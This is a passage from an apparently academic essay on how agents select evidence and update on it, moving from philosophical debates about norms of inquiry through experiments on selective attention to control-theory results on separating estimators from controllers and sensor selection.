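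Flamini also rejects the instrumental principle as Friedman states it, because wanting to know how to hide a business partner's body doesn't create a duty to find out. Friedman had set such cases aside by assuming that her inquirers have excellent reason to pursue their questions. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen has proposed replacing the principle with the claim that a reason to find out an answer is also a reason to do anything that would probably help, including believing the right answer. Evidence would then support a belief only because there is some reason to settle the question. Flamini objects that, on this proposal, someone who had promised a diabetic friend to find out how much sugar would kill her would have a reason to run lethal experiments on other diabetics.

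The carbonara case makes it plausible that ignorance alone doesn't oblige anyone to start an inquiry. It less clearly shows how a person should conduct one. The doctor's duty to diagnose her patient is practical, but if both tests are equally quick, safe and free, the better choice is the one that would better distinguish illness from health. Someone could describe choosing the worse test as a practical mistake about an epistemic matter, or simply as an epistemic mistake. Flamini's argument doesn't establish which description is correct.

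### What other people need to know about a belief

In *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, Domínguez argues that Friedman's proposal would distort how we ordinarily assess beliefs. In Domínguez's example, Erika is out for a walk when she looks at a reliable website and learns that a film is showing at eight. Eric forms the same belief from the same website, but he is an estate agent who should be checking a property for problems before his clients arrive in five minutes. If the instrumental principle is epistemic, Erika was epistemically permitted to form her belief and Eric wasn't, although their evidence is identical. The difference comes entirely from Eric's urgent task, and Domínguez thinks this makes epistemic permission depend far too much on practical circumstances.

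In another of Domínguez's cases, Marcus is sitting on a bench when he should be at home doing his schoolwork. He clearly sees a running man go into number 12. The police arrive, looking for a pickpocket, and Marcus tells them where the man went. They have good reason to ask whether the street was well lit and whether Marcus is sober, but no reason to ask about his schoolwork. If he wasn't epistemically permitted to form the belief because he should have been at home, it becomes hard to explain why he may pass it on and why the police may rely on it.

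Haziza and Thorstad can explain this easily, since they hold that a person can form a good belief at the wrong time. Friedman could say the same, but she describes the resulting combination of verdicts as uncomfortable. The objection therefore counts against merging the norms, but it doesn't settle whether Marcus's inattention to his schoolwork was some other kind of epistemic failing.

Friedman can still ask why anyone should follow epistemic norms if they aren't norms of inquiry. Domínguez answers by distinguishing a norm's authority from its conditions of correctness. Perhaps we care whether our beliefs are correct only because we have questions to answer. But a belief could still be correct because it is true or fits the evidence, and neither depends on our questions. On this view, Giada's belief about the bird is correct even if nobody has any reason to care.

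### Attention that goes wrong

People often select evidence without deciding to inquire. The members of Susanna Siegel's prejudiced hiring committee, for example, never chose to look for weak points. Siegel argues in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017) that a pattern of attention like theirs can itself be irrational. If the members have inferred from a prejudice that the candidate is probably weak, and this conclusion directs their attention as they read, the pattern inherits the irrationality of the inference.

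Siegel's explanation would bring selection and belief under one standard, at least where inferences control attention. Zachary Irving objects that they often don't. People also explore, letting their eyes or thoughts wander with no conclusion to guide them. Exploring lets them find evidence they had no reason to look for, though someone who only explored would never get through an application. There seem to be better and worse ways of balancing exploration with directed attention. But no inference controls wandering attention, so it can't inherit rationality or irrationality from one, and if exploration can go epistemically well or badly, it needs some other standard.

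Mona Simion defends epistemic duties to attend, arguing that someone who fails to take up easily available evidence can be at fault even if all their beliefs fit the evidence they did take up. Friedman and Falbo both cite her earlier work as arguing against epistemic norms for action. The two positions are compatible if taking up evidence is part of how a mind forms beliefs rather than something a person decides to do. The duty must have limits, though, because the window counter would constantly violate a duty to take up all easily available evidence.

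Carolina Flores and Elise Woodard argue that epistemic norms apply to gathering evidence as well as to using it. According to Domínguez, their reason is that people who gather evidence badly are open to a distinctive kind of epistemic blame. A committee member who reads only the negative reference letters seems to be a good example. We might criticise this person both for being unfair to the candidate and for being in no position to judge. The second criticism would apply even if the candidate never found out and lost nothing by it. The doctor at the window is open to the same criticism. It is therefore plausible that an agent who updates perfectly on badly chosen evidence can be epistemically at fault, even though her belief is not at fault.

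### Two assessments and one standard

Selection and updating could both be epistemically good or bad without being judged by the same standard. Thorstad, for example, accepts that some norms of inquiry are epistemic, because they derive from the value of truth, but denies that they are norms for belief. Flores and Woodard also hold that only some norms of inquiry are epistemic.

Suppose accuracy is what matters in both inquiry and belief. Two doctors each have a patient with a 0.30 probability of illness, and each can run one test. The first chooses the less accurate test and updates perfectly on the result. The second chooses the more accurate test but overreacts to a positive result, raising her probability of illness to 0.90 when the evidence supports 0.79. The first doctor's expected squared error is about 0.14, and the second's is about 0.09. The second can expect to end up closer to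 the truth, but after a positive result her belief doesn't fit her evidence.

Someone who favours a single standard can accommodate this by saying that each doctor should minimise expected error at every step. When choosing a test, that means averaging over the results it might give, and when updating, it means holding the actual result fixed. He broke the standard when choosing and she did when updating. The position is coherent, and the accuracy version of Good's theorem supports it.

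Accuracy can't be the whole standard, however. Carr imagines a biologist who can either observe an unpredictable miniature ecosystem or burn it to ash. If she burns it, nearly all her beliefs about it will be accurate from then on. The norms of inquiry surely don't require her to burn it. And if believing that she will burn it would cause her to do so, the norms of belief don't require her to believe that. Carr concludes that inquiry and belief both aim to discover truths, not to create them. This shared aim is important, but it doesn't help the biologist decide what to observe.

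Trade-offs are a more serious difficulty for a single standard. The window counter isn't irrational if she ignores a hundred facts about passers-by to learn one fact about a building. Enzo believes one falsehood and learns a hundred truths as a result, but his belief is still irrational. A standard for selecting evidence has to permit such trade-offs, while a standard for belief apparently has to rule them out, even if both standards are epistemic.

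## Whether an agent can correct for its own selective attention

The window counter chose to ignore the people going past, but more often people notice some things and miss others without choosing to. These habits act as a protocol because they determine which evidence a person takes in from each situation. The Monty Hall contestant could correct for the host's habits by asking what he would have done if the car had been elsewhere. To correct for her own habits in the same way, a person has to know what she would have noticed if things had been different.

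### Professor Polder's comments

*Ideological Bayesians*, a 2024 post by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, describes a professor called Polder whose fans find him insightful and whose critics find him aggressive. He is average on both counts. Half of his comments are aggressive, half are insightful, and the two features are independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. Fans and critics start with these probabilities. They can't take in everything about a comment, so each person answers only one question about it, either whether it was aggressive or whether it was insightful.

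The critics are quick to spot aggression. If a comment is aggressive, they notice only that; otherwise, they notice whether it is insightful. What they notice is always true, and they then conditionalise on it.

| Comment | What a critic notices | Her confidence that it was aggressive | Her confidence if she allows for her habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| aggressive, not insightful | aggressive | 1 | 1 |
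| aggressive, insightful | aggressive | 1 | 1 |
| not aggressive, insightful | insightful | 0.5 | 0 |
| neither | not insightful | 0.5 | 0 |
| **average** | | **0.75** | **0.5** |

A critic's average confidence that a comment was aggressive therefore rises from 50% to 75%, although she never conditionalises on anything false. Her average confidence that it was insightful stays at 50%. The fans instead notice insight whenever it is there and otherwise check for aggression, so their average confidence rises to 75% for insight and stays at 50% for aggression.

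More comments make this worse. Dorst simulated fans and critics who each heard the same 100 comments. The average critic ended up thinking about 75 were aggressive, and the average fan thought about 50 were. Dorst calls Polder "rather aggressive" if more than 55% of his comments are aggressive. By the end, a typical critic was over 99% confident that he was, and a typical fan was only about 10% confident. The critic is so certain because she knows that about 50 comments were aggressive and treats the other 50 as coin tosses, so she expects a total of 75, give or take three or four.

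The critic's evidence violates coarsening at random because "it was insightful" is true of many aggressive comments, but she never learns this about any of them. Her selector responds to the comment itself, which contains more than she records. Her perception registers the aggression before she settles on a question, much as the doctor's colleague had seen the biopsy before ordering the test. If she instead tossed a coin before each comment to decide which question to ask, naive conditioning would leave her average at 50%.

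Dorst thinks limited agents usually can't decide in advance which questions to ask. For example, viewers told to watch an exercise ball in a video of a room see it slowly disappear, but most miss the lights appearing on the Christmas tree and about a dozen other changes. Nobody could have listed all the questions worth asking about the room before seeing it.

### Using the fact that one checked

The last column of the table shows the correction. A critic who knows her habit can treat the fact that she checked for insight as further evidence. She checks for it only when a comment isn't aggressive, so her confidence that the comment was aggressive should fall to zero, and her average returns to 50%. Once she makes this correction, she learns more with her habit than she would by asking the same question every time, because she always learns whether the comment was aggressive and half the time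 also learns whether it was insightful.

Real habits are less regular. Suppose a critic checks for aggression with probability $a$ when it is there and $b$ when it isn't, and otherwise checks for insight. If she ignores the habit, her average confidence in aggression is

$$\tfrac12\left[a + \tfrac{1-a}{2}\right] + \tfrac12\left[\tfrac{1-b}{2}\right] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{a-b}{4}.$$

Any difference between $a$ and $b$ biases her. In a milder version of Dorst's example, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.5, which gives an average confidence of 60%. To correct this, she should lower her confidence to 1/6 whenever she finds that she has checked for insight. But this figure depends on $a$ and $b$, so if she thinks $a$ is only 0.7, she will lower her confidence only to 0.375, and her average will still be about 56%.

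Keeping a log of which question she asked about each comment, and the answer, wouldn't be enough for her to work out her habit unless she already knew Polder's true rate of aggression. With the milder habit, she will record aggression in 45% of comments, no aggression in 25%, and an answer about insight for the other 30%. She can't tell from the log how many of that 30% were aggressive, so the true rate could be anything from 45% to 75%, with a different habit to match each figure. She could find the rate by choosing some comments at random beforehand and checking those for aggression whatever else caught her attention, but she would then be changing how she selects evidence as well as how she updates on it.

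Dorst grants that people with perfect access to their own biases could in principle correct for them, but replies that real people lack this access because habits of attention are largely unconscious and hard to detect. To notice the pattern, they would also have to ask a different question, about their own responses, and these agents can't ask every question. The reply seems right so far. A critic with the strict habit finds aggression every time she checks for it, which ought to make her suspicious, but she will notice this only if she thinks to keep count.

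The rest of the reply is conjecture, as Dorst says. He expects the polarisation to persist in natural extensions of the model even after fans and critics learn that they disagree. He also conjectures that virtually any correlation between the truth and the questions people ask will produce similar results. The formula above supports this for a habit that depends on aggression, but the fans' case shows that the claim needs qualifying. Their questions depend on whether a comment was insightful, which is unrelated to whether it was aggressive, so their estimate of aggression stays accurate even though they ignore their habit.

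### When beliefs decide what gets recorded

Dorst takes the habits of fans and critics as given. *Selective Attention and Learning* (Schwartzstein, 2009) models how such habits might arise. In this model, a person records a detail only if he thinks it sufficiently likely to help him predict what he cares about, and that threshold is higher when he is busier.

Schwartzstein's example is a student who wants to predict whether people will be friendly. He always notices whether someone is a professor and whether they were friendly, but he may fail to record whether they met at work or at play. In truth only the setting matters: everyone is friendly at play and nobody is at work. The student meets people in these proportions:

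| | Not a professor | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Play | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Suppose an agent thinks the setting is 0.2 likely to matter, but is so busy that he records only details he thinks are at least 0.3 likely to matter, so he doesn't record the setting. Over time he finds that non-professors are friendly 62% of the time (0.40/0.65) and professors 29% of the time (0.10/0.35). He becomes convinced that being a professor makes people less friendly.

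The student follows Bayes' rule throughout, but he treats a blank as if it were another kind of setting. Every entry is blank, so he sees no variation that could show whether the setting matters, and his 0.2 never changes. Schwartzstein proves that if a person is always equally busy, he eventually either always records the detail or never does, depending partly on what he believed at the start. Someone who has never suspected a food allergy, for example, may be unable to tell a doctor whether his headaches are worse after certain meals.

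The student makes a different mistake from Polder's critics. His blanks don't depend on where a conversation took place, so his two percentages are correct for someone who knows only a person's occupation. His mistake is to apply them to a particular party or meeting, and to treat occupation as the cause.

A more sophisticated student would remember that each blank stood for either work or play. Schwartzstein assumes that the student knows how often he meets each group in each setting, so the student could calculate that the setting alone would produce exactly the 62% and 29% he has observed. But the theory that only occupation matters also fits those figures, so he can't tell from his records which theory is right. Better updating can show him that he might be wrong, but he has to start recording where his conversations take place to find out whether he is. A few friendly professors at parties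 would then be enough to refute his theory.

In a version of the model where busyness varies from day to day, the student sometimes records the setting by chance and eventually learns to pay more attention to it. He learns faster when his observations are harder to explain without the setting. But they can be easy to explain without it even when he badly misjudges professors, so a large bias can take a long time to disappear.

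Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, ask more generally when someone will discover that her beliefs about the world are wrong. They imagine a patient who is sure that colds rarely clear up quickly without medicine. To see whether the medicine is worth the money, she tracks how fast she recovers when she takes it, but she sees no reason to keep track when she doesn't. Her colds clear up just as fast without it, but she never finds out. If she had been unsure how long an untreated cold lasts, she would have tracked those colds too and discovered her mistake.

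In their main model, the patient can go back to any past observation she considers useful, and she attends to everything she thinks might eventually help. Her error persists because she sees no benefit in looking at the evidence against it. Anyone who might correct for her own selective attention has the same difficulty. A critic of Polder would review her choice of questions only if she already suspected that it affected her opinion of him.

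### Seaweed farmers and the size of their pods

Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, tested a version of this model with seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers attach small pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in the sea. Almost all of them had an opinion about the best distance between pods, but about 85% didn't know the size of their own pods and wouldn't guess the best size. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*, the sample was 232 farmers.

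The researchers ran trials on the farmers' own plots, varying both spacing and pod size. The farmers were close to the best spacing but far from the best size. They already had plenty of data on size from what amounted to a rough experiment every season, since farmers who pay no attention to pod size cut pods of many sizes.

Taking part in the trial changed the farmers' pod sizes very little. They changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary of the yields from their own plots, broken down by pod size. This suggests that they could learn from the relationship between pod size and yield once they saw it, but had trouble noticing it. The design doesn't fully isolate noticing from updating. The researchers also did the arithmetic for the farmers, who may have found the summary more persuasive because it came from researchers.

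### Numbers that people know they haven't seen

If people fail to correct for their own attention only because they don't know their habits, they should do better when told exactly how their evidence was selected. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants the selection rule. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it added others to make three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

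In one round, a participant who saw 150 and guessed "above" would then see 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must both be below 100, so each is 70 on average, and the best estimate is

$$\frac{150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70}{6} = 110.$$

The median answer was 120. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, so they had the same information without having to infer it. Their median answer was 110.

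Enke scored each answer from 0, for the correct estimate, to 1, for averaging the visible numbers. On this scale, the 74 people who faced the selection problem scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 40 in the control group. Their average was middling, but few people consistently made a partial correction. Across this group and two similar ones, the answer that 60% of participants gave most consistently was either exactly right or exactly the average of the visible numbers, although individual answers were noisy. Feedback on six earlier rounds didn't help.

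Most participants seemed able to work out what the hidden numbers were likely to be. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers known to be all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. Another group saw four of eight numbers chosen at random. Because the selection was unbiased, they only had to remember that each unseen number was 100 on average. Many of them still averaged the visible numbers, and the scores were distributed much as before.

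Making the arithmetic harder also increased neglect. In a simple version, every number was either 70 or 130. In a complex version, the low numbers were all 70 but the high ones were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. For anyone who had guessed "above", every hidden number was a 70 in both versions, so the hidden numbers were equally easy to fill in. Neglect scores were still about 0.25 to 0.3 lower in the simple version. They were also lower when participants averaged two numbers instead of six. Enke attributes this to people being less likely to ask themselves what is missing when they are busy calculating.

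Reminding participants to pay attention to the numbers they hadn't been shown reduced the median neglect score from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. The reminder didn't explain how to correct for the hidden numbers, so much of the neglect must have occurred because participants hadn't thought of them. Some neglect remained, so some participants probably struggled with the correction itself.

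This design separates selection from updating more cleanly than the farming study does, because the computer selected the numbers by a published rule and the control group received equivalent information. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how people handled the selection. Yet their main mistake seems to have been another failure of attention, this time to the selection rule. So a person who knows the rule may still not apply it, because they may not think of it at the right moment.

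The experiment is also an indirect test of Dorst's conjecture about disagreement. Enke (2017), in an earlier draft of *What You See Is All There Is*, had people solve a similar problem and then showed them the answers of two others who had received the same information. People overwhelmingly kept their original answers, whether or not they had corrected for the selection. Those who hadn't corrected for it were fairly confident in their own approach. Disagreement gave them a reason to look for a mistake but no clue about where to find it. A computer made the selection, though, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to evidence about their own habits of attention.

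### Attention when people take sides

The accusation that people see only what they want to see is hard to test, because someone with a strong prior will reasonably find opposing arguments less convincing. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used the fact that the order in which a Bayesian receives evidence doesn't affect her final belief. If learning which side they are on changes how people take in later information, the order will matter.

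In the first study, 1,500 Americans read about six real ballot measures. For each measure, they saw an argument for or against it and the names of politicians who had taken sides, with supporters from one party and opponents from the other. Half of the time the endorsements came first. Participants said they were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for a measure when their own party's politicians endorsed it than when the other party's did. This effect was no larger when the endorsements came before the argument, and the data ruled out a difference of more than about one point. Participants also showed no sign in memory tests of remembering convenient arguments better. Party loyalty apparently didn't distort how they processed the arguments.

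The second study, which found something different, randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against each of three measures. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and others afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, arguing for a measure instead of against it raised support by about 7 points. The effect was 4.7 points larger among those who learned it beforehand.

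Selective attention could explain the extra effect. While reading, people who knew they would argue in favour moved about 2 points towards support relative to those who knew they would argue against. People were also slightly more likely to use a helpful fact in their argument if they knew when they read it that it would help. But Little and Nunnari chose these two tests after seeing the data. Their planned test was whether people remembered helpful facts better when they knew their side in advance. The result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.

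Because the design holds fixed what appeared on the screen, it can show that something went wrong between people being shown the facts and forming their beliefs, but not whether they skipped the inconvenient facts or read them and gave them too little weight. Little and Nunnari's own model combines ignoring a piece of information and forgetting it into a single step, whether a person "accepts" it. Part of the effect may also come from people shifting towards their assigned side twice, once when they learn which side it is and again when they write the argument.

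If selective attention is the explanation, these participants had an advantage over Polder's critics, because they knew they had been reading to argue one side and that the researchers had picked that side at random. Looking for useful points was sensible while they were preparing an argument. When they later reported their own opinions, they could have allowed for this selective reading, but on average they evidently didn't do so fully.

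Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, controlled the new evidence more tightly. In their first experiment, 314 people judged which of two types of disease a patient had, each with two variants. They learned how common each variant was and then saw two conflicting test results. In one condition, one result pointed to the common variant of the likelier type, and the other to the rare variant of the less likely type. A perfect Bayesian would become more confident in the likelier type. Since the researchers gave different groups opposite starting information, the same two results should have moved the groups' beliefs further apart.

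People moved in roughly the right direction, but less than they should have. About 45% became more confident in their original view, compared with about 31% in a control condition, but the average change was no larger than in the control. The model that fit best assumed that people consider only two possibilities at a time. Limited attention therefore reduced polarisation in this case.

A second experiment, with 1,206 people, used problems in the participants' home states, such as acidic lakes. Half the participants had a reason to reject one of the two explanations, because it would mean a 5% increase in their taxes. This made no significant difference to how they updated on the test results. However, people who considered the issue more relevant to themselves had less confident initial beliefs when no tax was at stake, and marginally more confident ones when it was. The researchers suggest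 that motivation affects which existing beliefs and memories people treat as relevant, but not how they evaluate new evidence.

The first half of that suggestion is much less well supported than the second. Within each condition, people saw equivalent test results whether or not a tax was at stake, so the experiment measures fairly directly how motivation affects updating on new evidence. The finding about relevance came from exploratory analysis, and Gelpí and colleagues call it preliminary. In support of it, they report that liberals and moderates started out leaning towards blaming human activity for the acidity, whichever cause the initial information favoured, while conservatives leaned neither way. This suggests that people drew on beliefs from outside the task, but it doesn't show which background facts they recalled or whether the tax affected which ones they recalled.

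## Whether a selector and an updater can be designed apart

Professor Polder's critics have to correct for habits of attention that they never chose and can't easily observe. An engineer building a machine is better placed, because she can choose how it selects evidence and give the updater an exact description of that process. She might also hope to have separate teams design the selector and the updater, then combine their work. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as rockets and chemical plants, has a well-known theorem about when a similar task can be divided without making the result worse.

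### Estimating and steering

A boat should be at position 0 on a line. The navigator can't see where it is, but after the latest noisy reading her belief is a bell curve with mean 6 and variance 4. The pilot can shift the boat by $u$, and the cost is the square of its final distance from 0 plus the square of the shift. On average this comes to

$$(6+u)^2 + 4 + u^2,$$

which is lowest at $u=-3$. A pilot who knew for certain that the boat was at 6 would make the same shift. The navigator's uncertainty adds 4 to the cost whatever the pilot does, so the pilot can treat her estimate as the truth. Control theorists call this *certainty equivalence*. The navigator can build the most accurate estimator without knowing the pilot's costs, and the pilot can work out the best steering rule for a boat whose position is known. Together they do as well as any joint design, which is the *separation principle*.

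Over many moves this is less obvious, because today's shift might affect how uncertain the navigator is tomorrow. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that an estimate with the smallest error doesn't automatically lead to optimal control, so the combination needs its own proof. The proof works because a known shift moves the boat and the estimate by the same amount, which leaves the error unchanged. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) says that early accounts commonly assumed the error was unchanged without checking. In continuous time, a proof has to rule out that a nonlinear steering rule extracts extra information from the data. This difficulty doesn't arise when the boat moves in discrete steps.

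*The modularity of action and perception revisited* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2018) lists five conditions for the principle. The system and its sensors are linear, the noise is Gaussian, its variances are known, the cost is quadratic, and the estimator knows every input, including the pilot's commands. Some of these matter more than others. If there are rocks just past 0, the cost is no longer quadratic, and the pilot should keep further away when the navigator is less sure. The navigator then has to report her variance as well as her best guess, but she can compute both as before. But if nobody tells her about the shift of 3, her estimate will be wrong by 3. Baltieri and Buckley think a living creature might approximately satisfy the first four conditions, but doubt that "approximate" separation is well defined for the fifth. Neuroscientists dispute whether the brain's sensory areas receive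 an accurate copy of its motor commands.

A weaker kind of separation needs only a single controller with a full record of its observations and actions. Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, explains that such a controller can always be split without loss into an estimator, which turns the record into a belief state, and an actuator, which turns the belief state into an action. The estimator doesn't depend on the costs or on the actuator's rule. As *Separation of Learning and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) puts it, future belief states depend on the decision made, not on the strategy behind it. In the same way, the doctor's calculation didn't depend on her reasons for ordering a test. The actuator's task is no easier after the split, because the actuator still has to consider how each action will change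 later belief states.

The stronger theorem is also less relevant to selection than it looks, because the pilot isn't selecting evidence. The pilot's shifts change the boat's position but not how much the navigator will learn.

### Choosing sensors in advance

Suppose the navigator can also choose between two sensors, with noise variances of 1 and 4. Starting from a variance of 4, they leave her with

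$$\frac{1}{\frac14+\frac11}=0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\frac14+\frac14}=2.$$

The reading appears in neither formula. A surprising reading moves her estimate further than an expected one, but both leave her equally uncertain. So before setting off, she can work out how uncertain each possible sequence of sensors would leave her. *On Multi-Step Sensor Scheduling via Convex Optimization* (2012) uses this to calculate the best schedule offline. Kreidl shows that the steering rule stays the same when the sensors differ in accuracy and price.

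In *A Unified Approach to Optimally Solving Sensor Scheduling and Sensor Selection Problems* (2023), designers can decouple sensor selection from control, but the control problem determines how heavily they weight each error they minimise. If an error in position matters ten times as much as one in speed, the sensor schedule should favour sensors that measure position. The sensor team can work alone once the control team has supplied these weights. In *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015) find that the design separates into a sensor, a filter and a controller in a linear-Gaussian problem where the aim is to control the system adequately using as little information from the observations as possible.

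None of this is typical of learning in general. Suppose an agent has two coins, and each coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent has flipped each coin twice and has one flip left. The variance of a coin's chance of heads is now 0.0375 if its two results matched and 0.05 if they differed. Another flip would reduce that variance by 0.0075 on average in the first case and by 0.01 in the second. So if one coin's results matched and the other's differed, the agent should flip the coin whose results differed. A schedule written in advance couldn't specify which coin that would be, so the selector has to use the current belief.

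### Actions that steer and inform

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller of an uncertain process has to both direct the process and probe it to learn what it is controlling. He called this *dual control*. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a very simple case. A machine has an unknown setting $\theta$. An input $u$ produces a reading of $\theta u$ plus noise with variance 1, so a larger input gives clearer evidence about $\theta$, and an input of zero gives none. The reading changes the variance of the agent's belief about $\theta$ from $P$ to $P/(1+Pu^2)$.

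Suppose the ideal input is $\theta$ itself, the loss from each input is its squared distance from $\theta$, and the agent's belief about $\theta$ has mean 0 and variance 4. Over two rounds, an agent that acts on its best guess enters 0, learns nothing, enters 0 again, and expects a total loss of 4 + 4 = 8. An agent that starts with an input of 1 expects a loss of 1 + 4 = 5 in that round, but the variance of its belief falls to 0.8. It then enters its new best guess, with an expected loss of 0.8, for a total of 5.8. Starting with 1 deliberately raises the expected loss in the first round to lower the total, and a designer who treated estimation and control separately would have no reason to do it.

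Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued in 1974 that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds exactly when actions can't affect the variance of the agent's estimate. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a flaw in half of the argument and a counterexample. Wang and colleagues show that acting on the best guess can still be optimal when the action affects what the agent learns, provided the expected future cost doesn't depend on the action. Roughly, this happens when the future cost depends only on the true $\theta$, even though the agent doesn't know what that cost will be. Learning more can't lower such a cost on average, just as an extra test had no value to the doctor once it could no longer change her choice of treatment.

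Sensors whose accuracy depends on location also create a dual effect. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives an agent a sensor with noise variance $1+x^2$ at position $x$. By the standard approximation, an agent that stays at 0 reduces its belief variance from 2 to about 0.67, while one that moves to 2 ends at about 1.43. If the noise were the same everywhere, every move would be equally informative. Active inference, which uses one model both to update beliefs and to choose observations, would then give no reason to explore, and the agent would behave like a separate estimator and controller. Using one model for both jobs is therefore compatible with a separated design, at least when there is nothing to gain from choosing where to look.

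### Two controllers with different information

Kreidl's splitting result assumes one controller and one record. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with two of each. The first controller observes the exact value of a quantity that varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. It can shift the quantity, for a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the shift. The second controller observes the shifted quantity through noise with variance 1 and has to cancel it, which amounts to estimating its value. The rest of the penalty is the second controller's squared error. In effect, the second controller is an updater, and the first decides what the second will observe.

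Linear rules are not the best ones here, even though everything is linear and Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. If the first controller does nothing, the expected cost is 25/26, or about 0.96, and no pair of linear rules does noticeably better. The first controller can instead use the state of the system to send the second a message, by always moving the quantity to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer. The shifts add about 0.40 to the expected cost, and the second controller can tell +5 from −5 almost perfectly, so the total is also about 0.40.

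Designing the two controllers in turn wouldn't lead to this. If the second controller's rule is linear, the best rule for the first is also linear, and vice versa. Two teams that start with linear rules and take turns improving their own will therefore stay near 0.96, and to do better they need to agree on a code.

The optimal rules were unknown for decades. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves exactly when linear rules are optimal. They always are when the standard deviation is 0.5 or less. When it is 5, the penalty for shifting would have to be at least about 3.9, instead of 0.04, for linear rules to be optimal. Below the boundary, every optimal rule for the first controller is nonlinear, and so irregular that no formula from a very broad class of "tame" functions describes it exactly. The problem is difficult because the second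 controller can't see the first controller's observations. If it could, and knew the first controller's rule, it would know the shifted quantity exactly.

### What a silent sensor reveals

Engineers often save battery power and bandwidth by having a sensor report only large readings. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4, and an exact sensor transmits only when the value is above 2 or below −2. The sensor stays silent about 68% of the time. Silence shows that the value lies between −2 and 2, which reduces the variance to about 1.16, but an updater that treats silence as no evidence leaves the variance at 4. *Improved event-based particle filtering in resource-constrained remote state estimation* (2022) treats silence as an observation that the reading was in the range that doesn't trigger a report. The updater needs the trigger rule to do this.

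Some designers ignore the information in silences. *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) does so to keep the estimator simple. The loss can be small. In one simulation in *Learning Hidden Markov Models for Linear Gaussian Systems* (2020), the best estimator that used the silences had an average error of 0.291, compared with 0.302 for a Kalman filter that ignored them. Using silences is awkward because a bell curve with its tails cut off is no longer Gaussian, so the usual formulas don't apply. *Event-triggered Observability* (2022) cites a proof that no reporting rule of this kind keeps the belief Gaussian if messages can also get lost.

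Another solution is to change the selector to suit an updater that can handle only Gaussian beliefs. *Multi-Sensor Scheduling for State Estimation with Event-Based, Stochastic Triggers* (2015) randomizes whether each sensor reports, with probabilities chosen so that the belief stays Gaussian even after a silence. For example, if an exact sensor stays silent with probability $e^{-x^2/8}$ when the value is $x$, silence has the same effect as a reading of 0 with noise variance 4. A prior variance of 4 then falls to 2, and the ordinary update formulas still apply.

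### What each part needs to know about the other

When selection is ignorable, a Bayesian updater needs no description of the selector. A team could therefore replace the selector without changing the updater, and the updater would remain correct as long as the new selector also worked only from the record.

The selector has no similar protection, because the best choice of sensor can depend on which updater will receive the reading. Suppose the navigator's accurate sensor, with noise variance 1, always reads 3 too high. An updater that corrects for this bias subtracts 3 and has an expected squared error of 0.8. An updater that doesn't correct for it gives the reading its usual weight of 0.8, which shifts the estimate by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and raises the expected squared error to 0.8 + 2.4² = 6.56, worse than taking no reading. The noisier sensor would leave either updater with an error of 2,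 so the accurate sensor is better for the first updater and the noisier one is better for the second. The choice is independent of the updater only when one option is at least as good for every updater the designer might use, which is a much stronger requirement than being more accurate.

The updater's protection also depends on memory. Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, simulate a robot that carries items along a corridor and acts only on its latest observation. One of its sensors reports correctly 70% of the time whether it is carrying anything. A "loaded" reading makes it 70% likely that the robot is loaded if its policy keeps it loaded half the time, but about 95% likely if its policy keeps it loaded 90% of the time. A robot that remembered its recent actions could use them to work out its chance of being loaded, but this one has to rely on how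 often its policy leaves it loaded. When attention is penalised lightly enough for the robot to follow a regular routine, a clock becomes better evidence of its load than the sensor. Fox and Tishby conclude that inference and control are coupled in such agents, so a designer has to optimise them together.

### Learners that average over data they chose

Most machine-learning systems adjust their parameters to reduce their average loss, or error, on a set of examples, rather than applying Bayes' theorem. In *active learning*, the program also chooses which examples people should label, usually the ones it estimates will be most informative.

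Suppose a program has to predict a single number for everyone in a group of 100 people. Ninety have a true value of 0 and ten have a true value of 10, so the number with the smallest average squared error is 1. The program can see which ten people are unusual but not anyone's value, and it asks for labels on those ten and on ten of the others. It then treats these twenty people as if they were the whole group, so it predicts 5. The selection was ignorable, since it depended only on what the program could see. A Bayesian who modelled the two kinds of people separately, and knew how many there were of each, would still get 1 from the same labels.

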